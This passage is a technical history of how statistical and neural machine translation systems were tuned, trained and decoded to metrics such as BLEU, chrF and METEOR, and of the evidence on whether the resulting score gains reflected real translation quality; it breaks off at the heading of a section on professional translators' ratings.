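In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) proposed choosing the weights that give the best metric score on a development set, a small collection of sentences with reference translations. The score changes only when new weights rank a different candidate translation first. It is otherwise flat, so methods that follow its slope don't work. Minimum error rate training (MERT) instead calculates exactly where the changes occur.

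If every weight except one, γ, is fixed, each candidate's score is a straight line, $a+b\gamma$, where *b* is the value of the feature that γ weights and *a* is the total contribution of the other features. The system picks the candidate whose line is highest at the chosen γ, so its choice changes only where another line crosses the highest one.

In this invented example with two sentences, γ is the weight on the number of words. The references have seven and eight words.

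| Candidate | *a* | Words (*b*) | Words matching the reference | Chosen when γ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | −4 | 5 | 4 | below 0.5 |
| 1B | −5 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| 1C | −8 | 8 | 5 | above 3 |
| 2A | −3 | 6 | 5 | below 1 |
| 2B | −5 | 8 | 6 | above 1 |

Together the two sentences have four intervals to check. With a simplified BLEU that counts only single words but keeps the brevity penalty, the scores are:

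| γ | Output | Matches | Brevity penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 1A, 2A | 9 of 11 | 0.695 | 56.9 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1B, 2A | 10 of 13 | 0.857 | 66.0 |
| 1 to 3 | 1B, 2B | 11 of 15 | 1 | 73.3 |
| above 3 | 1C, 2B | 11 of 16 | 1 | 68.8 |

MERT would set γ somewhere between 1 and 3, and no value outside that range scores higher on these candidates. Because it adds up the counts before computing the score, it can optimise corpus BLEU without a sentence-level substitute. It then varies another weight and repeats the search. When no single change helps any more, the system translates the development set again with the new weights, adds the new candidates to the pool and starts over. The search over each single weight is exact, but the whole procedure can end at a combination of weights that is only better than nearby ones.

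Och compared several training criteria across several test metrics and found that training on the evaluation metric often gave significantly better results. Most research groups evaluated with BLEU.

MERT tunes a small number of weights rather than choosing individual translations. A Google system from 2008 had about 20 weights, tuned on between 1,353 and 1,788 sentences depending on the language pair. That is too few to encode the wording of so many references, so much of the BLEU gain should carry over to new text. But the weights can fit any general bias in the metric, such as the bias towards a certain length in the example above. This effect also carries over to new text, so a fresh test set won't reveal it.

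### MBR decoding with several loss functions

A system tuned by MERT still output its most probable candidate. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, instead used MBR decoding to choose among the 1,000 most probable translations of each sentence, weighting each pseudo-reference by its probability. They wrote the rule as minimising a loss, which for BLEU is 1 − BLEU.

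They tried four losses: BLEU, word error rate (WER), position-independent error rate (PER) and one that compares grammatical structure. WER is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference. PER does the same but ignores word order. For the fourth loss, a program parses the source sentence and both translations into trees, finds the parts of each translation that correspond to each node of the source tree, and counts how often those parts differ.

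They illustrate the fourth loss with a Chinese sentence about exports from Guangdong. One candidate translation has "guangdong exported high-tech products", while the other has "guangdong 's high-tech products" and contains no verb. The reference uses the noun "export", so neither "exported" nor "'s" matches anything, and the two candidates get identical scores on BLEU (26.4), WER (70.6) and PER (23.5). The tree comparison gives an error rate of 65.4 for the candidate with a verb and 92.3 for the one without.

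Kumar and Byrne tested the four decoders on Chinese–English news from evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with four reference translations per sentence. A higher score is better for BLEU but worse for the other metrics.

| Evaluated by | Most probable translation | Selected by BLEU | Selected by WER | Selected by PER | Selected by tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
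| BLEU | 31.2 | 31.5 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 30.7 |
| WER | 64.9 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.1 |
| PER | 41.3 | 41.1 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Tree error | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 68.0 |

They called it a "matched condition" when the same loss both selected and evaluated the translations. Matching gave the best score on three of the four metrics. On the fourth, WER, tree-based selection did slightly better than selection by WER.

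The gains are small. Kumar and Byrne describe the matched ones as statistically significant in most cases, but they used 70% confidence intervals: ±0.3 for BLEU, ±0.9 for WER, ±0.6 for PER and ±1.0 for tree error. At the usual 95% level the intervals would be nearly twice as wide, and none of the four matched gains would fall outside them. (A test on paired differences between the decoders might have been more sensitive.)

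Selecting by WER or PER improved all four scores, while selecting by BLEU raised BLEU by 0.3 and barely changed the other three, with WER slightly worse. Inflation would produce a pattern like this, but so would noise at this scale, and nobody rated the translations.

### The case for matching

Evaluators scored systems on BLEU or WER, but the systems searched for the most probable sentence. That search is optimal only when nothing but an exact match counts, a standard that Kumar and Byrne call very harsh. If the evaluation gives partial credit, the system should take that into account when it chooses a translation. Kumar and Byrne presented MBR as a way to compensate for any mismatch between how a system chooses translations and how people evaluate them. Developers could also switch to a better metric when one was invented, without retraining the system from scratch.

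Kumar and Byrne thought it unlikely that any single metric, including BLEU, would capture every aspect of translation quality, and they saw this as a reason to build systems tuned to each criterion separately.

This argument holds for scores as long as the model predicts the references well, but it holds for quality only if the metric also keeps tracking quality among outputs chosen to score well on it. The evidence for trusting BLEU was of a different kind, from before tuning to BLEU had become routine. Papineni and colleagues had shown that BLEU ranked five Chinese–English systems much as people did. Coughlin (2003) compared BLEU and NIST (a variant of BLEU from the agency of the same name) with 124 human evaluations and found that the scores closely paralleled the judgements when the data sets were constant or large enough, even with a single reference. Coughlin also suggested that they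 may agree because human evaluators without enough context or expertise fall back on something close to counting matching n-grams.

### BLEU for tuning, selection and evaluation

By 2007 the two techniques were in use together. Ehling, Zens and Ney (2007) started with systems whose weights MERT had tuned to BLEU in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for BLEU*. They selected translations by expected sentence-level BLEU and evaluated them with corpus BLEU. The score rose on every test set. The smallest gain was 0.2 points, on Spanish–English speeches from the European Parliament, where the baseline scored 52.6. The largest was 1.1 points, on newsgroup posts, where the baselines scored 12.2 from Arabic and 9.4 from Chinese. Pools of 1,000 and 10,000 candidates gave identical results.

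Ehling and colleagues call this an improvement in translation quality, though they measured quality only with BLEU. One of their own examples gives reason for doubt. The reference translation describes the execution of a Saudi citizen "convicted of murdering a fellow citizen". The most probable translation is clumsy but keeps the conviction, saying the man was "found guilty of killing one of its citizens". The MBR version gains several n-gram matches by opening with "the saudi interior ministry announced in a", seven consecutive words that match the reference, but it omits the conviction and later says "saudi citizen was killed one of its citizens". In their other example, MBR recovers the words "constitutional oath", which the baseline had missed.

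Tromble, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Lattice Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, greatly enlarged the pool. A lattice is a network of words in which every path from start to finish is a translation. Because the paths share their parts, a lattice can hold an enormous number of them, about $10^{81}$ per sentence in the Arabic–English experiments. Nobody can compare that many translations in pairs, so Tromble and colleagues replaced BLEU with an approximation that adds up n-gram by n-gram. Leaving out a constant factor, a candidate's expected gain is

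$$G(h)=-|h|+\sum_{w}\frac{\#_w(h)\,P(w)}{4\,a\,b^{\,n-1}}$$

Here $|h|$ is the candidate's length in words, $\#_w(h)$ is how often the n-gram *w* occurs in it, *n* is the length of *w*, and $P(w)$ is the probability that a translation in the lattice contains *w*. The constant *a* is the typical BLEU precision for single words, and *b* is the typical factor by which matches drop with each word added to the n-gram. For Arabic–English, *a* was 0.85 and *b* was 0.72.

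The formula subtracts 1 for each word and adds credit for n-grams that appear in other translations in the lattice. A word that appears in every translation adds 0.29 on its own, so including it lowers the score by 0.71 if none of the longer n-grams around it occur elsewhere. If the word also completes a 2-gram, a 3-gram and a 4-gram that all appear in every translation, it adds 2.06 and raises the score by 1.06. A correct word can therefore lower the score if the words around it are unusual. The brevity penalty would normally counteract this by penalizing short translations, but Tromble and colleagues left it out because it made the results fluctuate from one test set to another.

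They reported these BLEU scores on the 2008 NIST test sets:

| Candidates | Pseudo-references | Arabic–English | Chinese–English | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable translation only | none | 43.7 | 27.9 | 41.4 |
| 1,000, with sentence-level BLEU | 1,000 | 43.9 | 28.3 | 42.0 |
| Lattice | Lattice | 44.9 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| 1,000 | Lattice | 44.6 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| Lattice | 1,000 | 44.1 | 28.0 | 42.1 |

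Cutting the candidates back to 1,000 made almost no difference, but cutting back the pseudo-references removed much of the gain. The lattice therefore helped mostly by giving a more accurate estimate of expected BLEU, not by offering more translations to choose from. This narrowed the estimation gap described in the previous section but did not address the quality gap. The experiments included no second metric or human ratings.

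### Translations that BLEU cannot tell apart

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) questioned what a higher BLEU score meant in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They began by counting the ways to reorder a translation without lowering its score. BLEU checks word order only inside matching n-grams, so cutting the output between neighbouring words that don't form a matching 2-gram and rearranging the pieces loses no matches. An output with *k* words and *b* matching 2-grams splits into $k-b$ pieces, which can be arranged in $(k-b)!$ orders.

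Their example is an 18-word sentence about a prisoner boarding a plane to Miami, with 10 matching 2-grams. Its words can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways that score at least as well as the original, including one that starts "which will he was, when taken". Some sentences from a leading 2005 system had more than $10^{73}$ such arrangements.

No working system would output most of these, because its language model would give them a very low probability. Callison-Burch and colleagues acknowledge that the variants are artificial. They argue that because so many translations of unequal quality share a score, BLEU can stay the same while quality falls, or rise without any improvement. The number of arrangements shrinks as the output gets closer to a reference, so the argument applies less strongly to a good system than to the systems of 2006.

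Their second argument came from the 2005 NIST evaluation for Arabic–English, where the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. Across seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in human scores for adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and 0.2% for fluency. Without the misranked entry, those figures rose to 87% and 74%.

But English speakers who knew no Arabic had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. The other six were statistical systems trained on the same parallel texts, and most had been tuned for BLEU with MERT. Tuning may have raised their scores relative to the edited entry, but human editing can also lower BLEU by producing wording that differs from the reference, and one outlier isn't enough to separate the two effects.

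Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared Systran, a commercial system based on hand-written rules, with statistical systems tuned to BLEU. They trained one statistical system on only 1/64 of the available data, so that its BLEU score was close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences, and they rated Systran far higher than its BLEU score suggested. Again the systems differed in more than their tuning, and people usually concluded that BLEU should be used only to compare similar systems, or versions of the same one.

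### Raising BLEU by leaving words out

Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008) showed in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* that BLEU could mislead even in comparisons between versions of one system, because its brevity penalty depends only on total lengths. If two references have ten words each, outputs of fifteen and five words incur no penalty, because both totals are twenty. A system can therefore produce long translations where it matches the references well and short ones elsewhere.

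The effect appeared in translations of a mixture of Arabic news and web text. One approach was to tune a separate system for each genre, and the other was to tune a single system on both.

| Test text | Single system | Separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| News | 47.9 | 51.1 |
| Web | 16.3 | 16.8 |
| Both together | 31.5 | 30.4 |

The separate systems had higher BLEU scores on the news and web text individually, but a lower score on the two combined. The single system's news translations were 14% longer than the reference length and its web translations were 13% shorter, so more of its words were in the news text, where they were more likely to match.

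In a second experiment, Chiang and colleagues gave MERT a direct way to exploit the metric by adding rules that let a Chinese–English system delete source words, and a feature whose weight MERT could tune. The tuned system deleted 7.7% of the words in the test set, and BLEU rose from 39.3 to 40.1. Some deletions were legitimate, since certain Chinese particles have no English counterpart, and deleting a badly translated word can make the rest more fluent. But in one example, the translation of a sentence about urban construction in Qinghai becoming a hotspot for foreign investment mentioned neither the construction nor Qinghai.

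To remove the possible benefits of deletion, they let the system delete only whole sentences. It dropped sentences making up 8.6% of the test input, and BLEU fell by 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant. METEOR, a metric that also matches word stems and synonyms, fell from 59.2 to 57.2. Another overlap metric, GTM, rose slightly for both kinds of deletion, so a researcher using it as the held-out check would not have detected the problem.

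Their fix, the strict brevity penalty, counts each output sentence only up to the length of its reference. In the example with fifteen and five words, the credited length is 10 + 5 = 15 against a reference total of 20, and the penalty becomes $e^{1-20/15}$, or 0.72. Under this version of BLEU, deleting words raised the score by an insignificant 0.2 points, and deleting sentences lowered it by 2.4. When they tuned the system to the revised metric, it stopped deleting sentences in the test set and deleted 5.0% of the words. China's 2008 national evaluation adopted the revised metric, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) describe in *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*.

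### Why smoothed BLEU made translations too short

Later tuning methods also had a length problem. MERT works well for about two dozen weights but not for thousands. Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) can handle more. It takes pairs of candidate translations of the same sentence and adjusts the weights so that the candidate with the higher metric score also gets the higher model score. This requires a metric score for each sentence, usually BLEU with add-one smoothing.

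Systems tuned for sentence-level BLEU+1 tended to produce translations that were too short. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced part of the problem to the smoothing, which raises the precisions, especially for short outputs, but leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. The penalty therefore no longer balances the precision. If one of four 4-grams matches, add-one smoothing raises the precision from 0.25 to 0.40. If four of sixteen match, the precision rises only to 0.29.

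The problem also arises because PRO scores one sentence at a time and does not account for the total length. Nakov and colleagues corrected PRO's objective, in part by smoothing the brevity penalty along with the precisions.

Tuning to an imperfect copy of BLEU could lower the reported BLEU score, because corpus BLEU penalises output that is too short overall. Developers who watched only BLEU therefore had a good chance of noticing this failure. They had little chance of noticing the one in the deletion experiment, where tuning raised the reported score by exploiting a flaw in BLEU.

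### Tuning to other metrics

Replacing BLEU with a metric that agreed better with human judges could still give systems a flawed target. Chiang and colleagues designed a second metric that counts matching n-grams and subtracts a penalty for each surplus word. When they tried different penalties on data from the 2007 WMT shared task, they got a higher correlation with human judgements, 78.9% against 71.6%, by turning the penalty into a reward. A system tuned to that version could raise its score without limit by adding irrelevant words. The correlation didn't reveal this because none of the systems in the task had done so. Chiang and colleagues suggested adding a few absurdly long and short outputs to such data sets.

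Researchers can test whether a metric makes a good target by tuning the same system to several metrics and asking people which output they prefer. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference and allows whole phrases to move, agrees well with human judgements of finished translations, but people tended to prefer models trained on BLEU or NIST to models trained on TER or WER. Their opinion of models trained on METEOR varied with the source language. Models trained on BLEU or NIST also held up better when scored with other metrics, so these two were the safer targets among the lexical metrics of 2010.

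By 2011, several metrics had matched human rankings of systems more closely than BLEU had, but most developers still tuned to BLEU. That year, WMT ran a pilot task in which the organisers supplied a fixed system and challenged metric designers to tune its parameters with their metrics, to see whether people would notice an improvement in the translations.

*Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation* (Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng, 2011) reported more encouraging results than those for TER. Human judges preferred translations from an open-source system tuned to TESLA, a family of metrics that can give credit for synonyms, to those from the same system tuned to BLEU. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) found that a simpler variant of BLEU could correlate better with human judgements than the standard version, and that the improvement carried over to a system tuned to it. The choice of target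 could make translations better or worse, but a metric's agreement with people on existing systems was not enough to predict which. These comparisons ranked targets against one another but didn't measure how much of a BLEU gain from tuning to BLEU reflected better translation. Measuring that would require human ratings of systems that had reached similar BLEU scores with and without such tuning.

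## 2016 to 2021: neural systems trained and decoded for BLEU

A neural translation system is a single network with millions of weights, ordinarily trained to predict each word of a human translation from the source sentence and the words before it. This training doesn't use BLEU, and the network never has to continue from its own mistakes because the earlier words always come from the human translation. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) addressed both points by having the network write whole sentences during training and rewarding it for their scores on BLEU and ROUGE-2 (a recall score on word pairs), which were also the test metrics and were chosen for that reason.

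### Google's experiment with a BLEU-like reward

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, tried the idea with 36 million English–French sentence pairs and 5 million English–German ones. They trained a model in the ordinary way and then refined it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and error to earn a higher reward. The refinement maximises the expected score of the model's own translations *h* against the human reference *r*:

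$$\sum_{h}P_{\text{model}}(h\mid x)\,u(h,r)$$

This training changes the model's probabilities to raise the expected score against a real reference. MBR decoding also maximises an expected score, but it keeps the model fixed and searches for the best *h*. For each source sentence, the training program samples 15 translations, scores them and subtracts the average score from each. It then makes translations that scored above the average more probable and those below it less probable.

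Because BLEU works badly on single sentences, Wu and colleagues used a variant they called GLEU. It counts all matching n-grams of one to four words, divides the total separately by the number of n-grams in the output (precision) and in the reference (recall), and takes the lower result. For the German sentence about the minister and the delegation, the near-copy has 17 matches, with 26 n-grams in the output and 30 in the reference, so its GLEU is 17/30, or 56.7 on a scale of 100. The reordered version has 12 matches and scores 40.0. GLEU needs no smoothing, but it still gives the higher score to the translation that leaves out "morning".

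Average BLEU across eight models rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French. For English–German it fell from 24.67 to 24.60, although it had risen by about 0.4 on the development set. Wu and colleagues combined the eight models into one system. Bilingual raters used a scale from 0 to 6 to score translations of 500 English–French sentences by this system, an older phrase-based system and a human translator.

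| English–French | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

The first neural system scored 3.35 BLEU points higher than the phrase-based system and 0.59 rating points higher, or about 0.18 rating points per BLEU point. Reinforcement learning added 0.81 BLEU points, which at that rate should have raised the rating by 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. The rate comes from two very different systems, though, and may be too high for two versions of the same one.

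Wu and colleagues suggest that 500 sentences may be too few, that raters may not notice so small a gain, or that BLEU doesn't match human judgments of quality. They give no confidence intervals. If the rating difference between the two neural outputs had a standard deviation of 1 across sentences, the 95% interval would be about ±0.09, narrow enough to rule out a gain of 0.14. With a standard deviation of 2, it would be about ±0.18, too wide to rule out that gain. Because they doubted the benefit, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

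Simpler changes to decoding also achieved part of the same BLEU gain. Searching by probability alone favours short output, so Google's decoder corrects for length and penalises translations that skip parts of the source. On the English–French development set, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 30.3 to 32.0 without these corrections, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with them. Wu and colleagues explain that the refined model had already learned to cover the whole sentence. Better coverage is a real improvement, but both neural systems in the human evaluation presumably had the corrections, so the raters would have seen little of it.

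### Minimum risk training

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, had already got much larger gains from a weaker system. Minimum risk training (MRT) samples up to 100 translations of each training sentence, adds the reference, and gives each candidate in this set *S* a weight based on its probability:

$$Q(h)=\frac{P_{\text{model}}(h\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{h'\in S}P_{\text{model}}(h'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

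Training then changes the model to raise the weighted average score of the set. If three candidates score 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3 and have weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, the average is 0.50. Shifting the weights to 70%, 20% and 10% raises it to 0.83. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.005, which makes the weights nearly equal, so the model learns from unlikely translations as well as likely ones. A translation a million times less probable than another still gets 93% of the other's weight.

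They trained with three different metrics and evaluated each model on all three, using Chinese–English validation data. (NIST is the BLEU variant mentioned earlier, and a lower TER is better.)

| Trained on | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the references | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| Sentence-level TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
| Sentence-level NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

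Training on BLEU gave the best or joint best result on every metric, so the gain was not limited to BLEU. Training on TER improved TER by seven points, but BLEU fell slightly and NIST dropped by more than a quarter. Judged by TER alone, this model would have looked almost as good as the one trained on BLEU. Length may be part of the reason. TER counts a wrong word and a missing word as one edit each, so leaving out a word the model would have got wrong does not worsen its score.

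Training on BLEU raised test-set BLEU by up to 7.2 points for Chinese–English, 1.4 for English–French and 1.6 for English–German. Two people compared the old and new Chinese–English translations of 100 sentences without knowing which was which. One preferred the new version for 54% of the sentences and the old for 22%, and the other preferred the new for 53% and the old for 25%. In one example, the old model translated a reference to two Senate foreign policy assistants as "a chinese foreign office assistant policy assistant", and the new model translated it correctly.

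These judgements are evidence of a real improvement, but they don't show whether it was as large as a gain of seven BLEU points would normally indicate. Shen and colleagues' weaker starting point probably explains much of the contrast with Google's result, because a weak system makes many plain errors, and correcting them raises both BLEU and quality. Before MRT, their Chinese–English system scored below a phrase-based system on two of the six data sets, and their English–French system scored 29.88 on the test set where Google's started from 38.95.

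*Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes a shared-task entry trained using MRT on add-one sentence BLEU, and *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) later used MRT to analyse the metrics themselves. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) found that rewarding similarity of meaning instead of BLEU produced better translations into English, as measured by semantic similarity, human evaluation and even BLEU. They attribute this to their reward giving partial credit, which distinguishes between translations that BLEU scores much the same.

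### A reward that carried no information

Results from reinforcement learning remained uneven. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, reported a record score for Chinese–English but called the training unstable. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that stronger baselines were difficult to improve on this way.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether the reward caused the gains. They refined a German–English system with a BLEU reward, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation the same reward regardless of quality, the score rose to 30.72.

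Their explanation is that training made the model more certain of what it already preferred. The simplest form of reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever the model samples, in proportion to the reward. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, and both earn the same reward, nine samples in ten strengthen the first token slightly and one in ten weakens it by nine times as much. The average change is zero, but most steps strengthen the first token. A real vocabulary has thousands of rare alternatives, many of which the model never samples in a short training run.

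The same scarcity of samples makes it hard to learn a better choice. Choshen and colleagues simulated a model with 30,715 tokens, in which the reward was 2 for the correct token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. Even after 100,000 steps, the correct token reached first place only if it had started in second. When their real translation model ranked a wrong token first, the correct one was in fourth place or lower about half the time. They also proved that the usual form of MRT doesn't maximise the expected reward, because it rescales the probabilities within each sample. In their counterexample, a parameter whose best value is 0.25 settles at about 0.295.

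Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, could not reproduce the gain from a constant reward. They fine-tuned two German–English systems on transcribed talks, one already trained on the same talks and the other trained on text from a different domain. The table gives both systems' BLEU scores on the talks.

| Training | Same domain | Different domain |
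|---|---|---|
| Before refinement | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its running average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| MRT with BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Ordinary training on the talks | – | 29.38 |

In the different domain, the constant reward made the model more certain of its top choice than any other reward did, but BLEU didn't change. So greater certainty alone doesn't explain the gains other rewards produced there. In the same domain, the model had little left to learn and every gain was small, which fits the half-point gains Choshen and colleagues observed.

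Sharpening is also unlikely to fully explain the results of Google's system. Its training subtracted the average reward, so a constant reward would have changed nothing. But these experiments used BLEU as both the reward and the main test, without human ratings. They can therefore show that a model learned from the reward, but not whether it learned to translate talks better or to word them like the references.

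### Why the most probable translation can be poor

In beam search, a wider beam finds more probable translations, but beyond a certain width their quality declines. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) replaced beam search with an exact search and found that the model's most probable translation is often empty.

In 2020 Eikema and Aziz argued that much of the blame for this failure lies in searching for the single most probable translation, rather than in the model. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.1% and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 good translations. Each good one then has a probability of just under 0.01%, so the empty translation is ten times more probable than any of them. But a translation sampled according to the model's probabilities would be good 999 times out of 1,000. Real models behaved somewhat like this. Depending on the language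 pair, 1,000 samples included an empty translation for between 3% and 33% of test sentences, and for those sentences it appeared only 1.2 times on average.

Random samples also resembled human translations fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced shorter text. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees that a model should be judged on more than its top choice, but asks what causes the bad top choices and whether searching for probable translations can still be useful.

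A single random sample makes a poor translation. For English–German news, random samples averaged 20.5 on METEOR, against 34.9 for beam search. Using the human reference to pick the best of 30 samples gave 35.7, so the pool contained good translations. MBR decoding, with METEOR as the utility and the same number of samples, reached 31.5. MBR decoding beat beam search where training data was scarce, averaging 26.0 against 24.3 on translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala.

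These translations were both selected and evaluated with METEOR, so the gain for Nepali and Sinhala could be inflated. The loss for German shows that selecting with the evaluation metric doesn't guarantee a higher score on it. Thirty samples of that quality give a poor estimate of how a candidate will score against a human reference.

### Sampling without bias

*Later-stage Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) takes the older approach of comparing beam-search candidates with one another, in this case by smoothed BLEU. Eikema and Aziz (2021) object that such a list over-represents the flaws of the most probable translations. They found that beam-search lists and nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens at each step, both gave biased estimates of expected utility, while unrestricted samples gave estimates that were correct on average.

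Candidates can come from any source, because a strange one does no harm if it scores badly. A pool that combined candidates from beam search, nucleus sampling and unrestricted sampling gave the best results. To save time, Eikema and Aziz first ranked the pool by a fast measure of word overlap and applied BEER, their main utility, only to the top 50. With 405 candidates, this cut the scoring time for an English–German test set from 23,156 seconds to 726, not counting the time MBR needed to generate its samples. Beam search took 194 seconds in total.

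BLEU had risen with BEER as the pool grew, but the two metrics sometimes disagreed when MBR was compared with beam search. On English–German, MBR with the combined pool scored 0.4 points higher than beam search on BEER and 0.4 lower on BLEU. On a newer test set with three references per sentence, MBR with a smaller pool scored 0.8 higher on BEER and 0.2 lower on BLEU. Translations from English into Romanian and Nepali improved on both metrics. Because the metrics disagree on German, the gain on BEER is weak evidence that those translations got better.

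Eikema and Aziz also tried four utilities with the same English–German model, choosing from 405 candidates. (chrF++ is chrF with word matches added.)

| Selected by | BLEU | chrF++ | METEOR | BEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | **37.5** | 60.2 | 55.9 | 63.3 |
| chrF++ | 34.9 | **61.4** | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| METEOR | 33.4 | 60.5 | **57.8** | 62.5 |
| BEER | 37.0 | 61.3 | 56.6 | **64.3** |

Scores on each metric are highest for the translations selected with that metric. Switching the utility from METEOR to sentence BLEU raises BLEU by 4.1 points and lowers METEOR by 1.9. The pattern holds for the other language pairs with few exceptions. One is English–Nepali, where selecting with either BEER or METEOR produces higher BLEU scores than selecting with sentence BLEU, probably because sentence BLEU only approximates the corpus score.

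Eikema and Aziz acknowledge that a bad translation might score well because of a weakness in the utility, but they expect this to be rare because the model gives such translations little probability. A large pool weakens that argument somewhat, since a translation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing among 1,005 samples. It must still resemble the pseudo-references to be chosen, and an odd translation usually won't. A mild bias in the utility that affects the ranking of every candidate is a more likely problem.

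The few human judgements of MBR-like decoding from this period were favourable. Eikema and Aziz cite Blain, Specia and Madhyastha (2017), who reordered beam-search lists with BEER and improved both BLEU and human evaluation scores. They also cite Borgeaud and Emerson (2020), whose similar method matched beam search on BLEU but did better with human judges. Professional translators did not rate translations selected by BLEU and chrF until later.

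### Preferences that pass from metric to output

Müller and Sennrich looked directly for such preferences. Their utilities were BLEU without smoothing and with three kinds of smoothing, chrF with four values of β, and METEOR with its usual emphasis on recall and with a more balanced setting. They selected translations from pools of 5 to 100 samples. No utility was best on every metric, and the highest scores on each metric went to translations selected with a closely related utility.

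The clearest effect was on length, here in tokens per sentence:

| Output | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 11.91 | 15.54 |
| Random sample | 11.73 | 15.15 |
| Beam search | 11.61 | 14.45 |
| Selected by smoothed BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 |
| Selected by chrF, β = 0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 |
| Selected by chrF, β = 1 | 11.48 | 14.16 |
| Selected by chrF, β = 2 | 12.50 | 15.88 |
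| Selected by chrF, β = 3 | 13.01 | 16.92 |

Random samples are nearly as long as the references, so most of the variation in length comes from the utility. Changing β from 0.5 to 3 takes the Azerbaijani–English output from 16% too short to 9% too long. A low β favours precision, which can be raised by leaving out words on which the samples disagree, while a high β favours recall, which can be raised by including more of the words that appear in any sample.

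Müller and Sennrich tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair of translations in both directions and taking the harmonic mean. With β = 2, this shortened the Azerbaijani–English output from 15.88 tokens to 14.16, the same length as with β = 1 and still 9% shorter than the references. Balancing precision and recall evidently doesn't guarantee the right length.

Popović had found that β = 2 agreed best with human rankings, but Müller and Sennrich point out that the best setting for evaluation need not be the best for selection. If researchers use chrF with β = 2 for both, the evaluation favours long output just as the selection does, so it is unlikely to expose the bias. Comparing the average length of the output with that of the references would reveal this bias without human ratings.

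The preference for common words has a similar origin. Suppose 70% of the samples use a common word and 30% use a rarer synonym, as human translators do. A candidate with the common word matches 70 of 100 pseudo-references at that point, and a candidate with the synonym matches 30. Unless the rest of the sentence makes up the difference, MBR always picks the common word, raising its share from 70% to 100%. Of the methods Müller and Sennrich compared, random sampling reproduced word frequencies most faithfully but had the worst translation scores.

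### Where consensus helped

On text like the training data, MBR approached beam search as the pool grew but didn't overtake it, even when scored with its own utility, chrF with β = 1. It was more useful on other kinds of text. Müller and Sennrich trained a German–English system on medical text and tested it on software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. MBR beat beam search on two of the four. It also produced fewer hallucinations, which are fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Like untranslated copies, hallucinations got low average scores. The study counted a translation as a hallucination if its chrF against the reference was below 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1.

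MBR helped most in the test described earlier, with untranslated copies in the training data. With few copies, MBR and beam search performed about equally. When copies made up between 5% and 25% of the examples, MBR scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search for Arabic–German. Müller and Sennrich call this test artificial because developers can easily remove copies before training.

The protection also depends on copies being rare among the samples. Identical copies score 1 against one another, while good translations of the same sentence overlap only partly. Suppose two good translations score 0.4 against each other on average, and a copy scores 0 against any translation. If 30% of the samples are copies and the rest are good translations, a copy averages 0.30 and a good translation 0.28, so MBR outputs the copy.

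## 2021 to 2022: professional translators judge BLEU and chrF selection

Freitag, Grangier and colleagues ran the first experiment described here in which professional translators rated output selected by BLEU or chrF. They used news articles, translated from English to German and from German to English. For each direction, one model produced several versions of the same text, each selected by a different utility function, and the translators marked the errors in every version.

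### How the experiment worked

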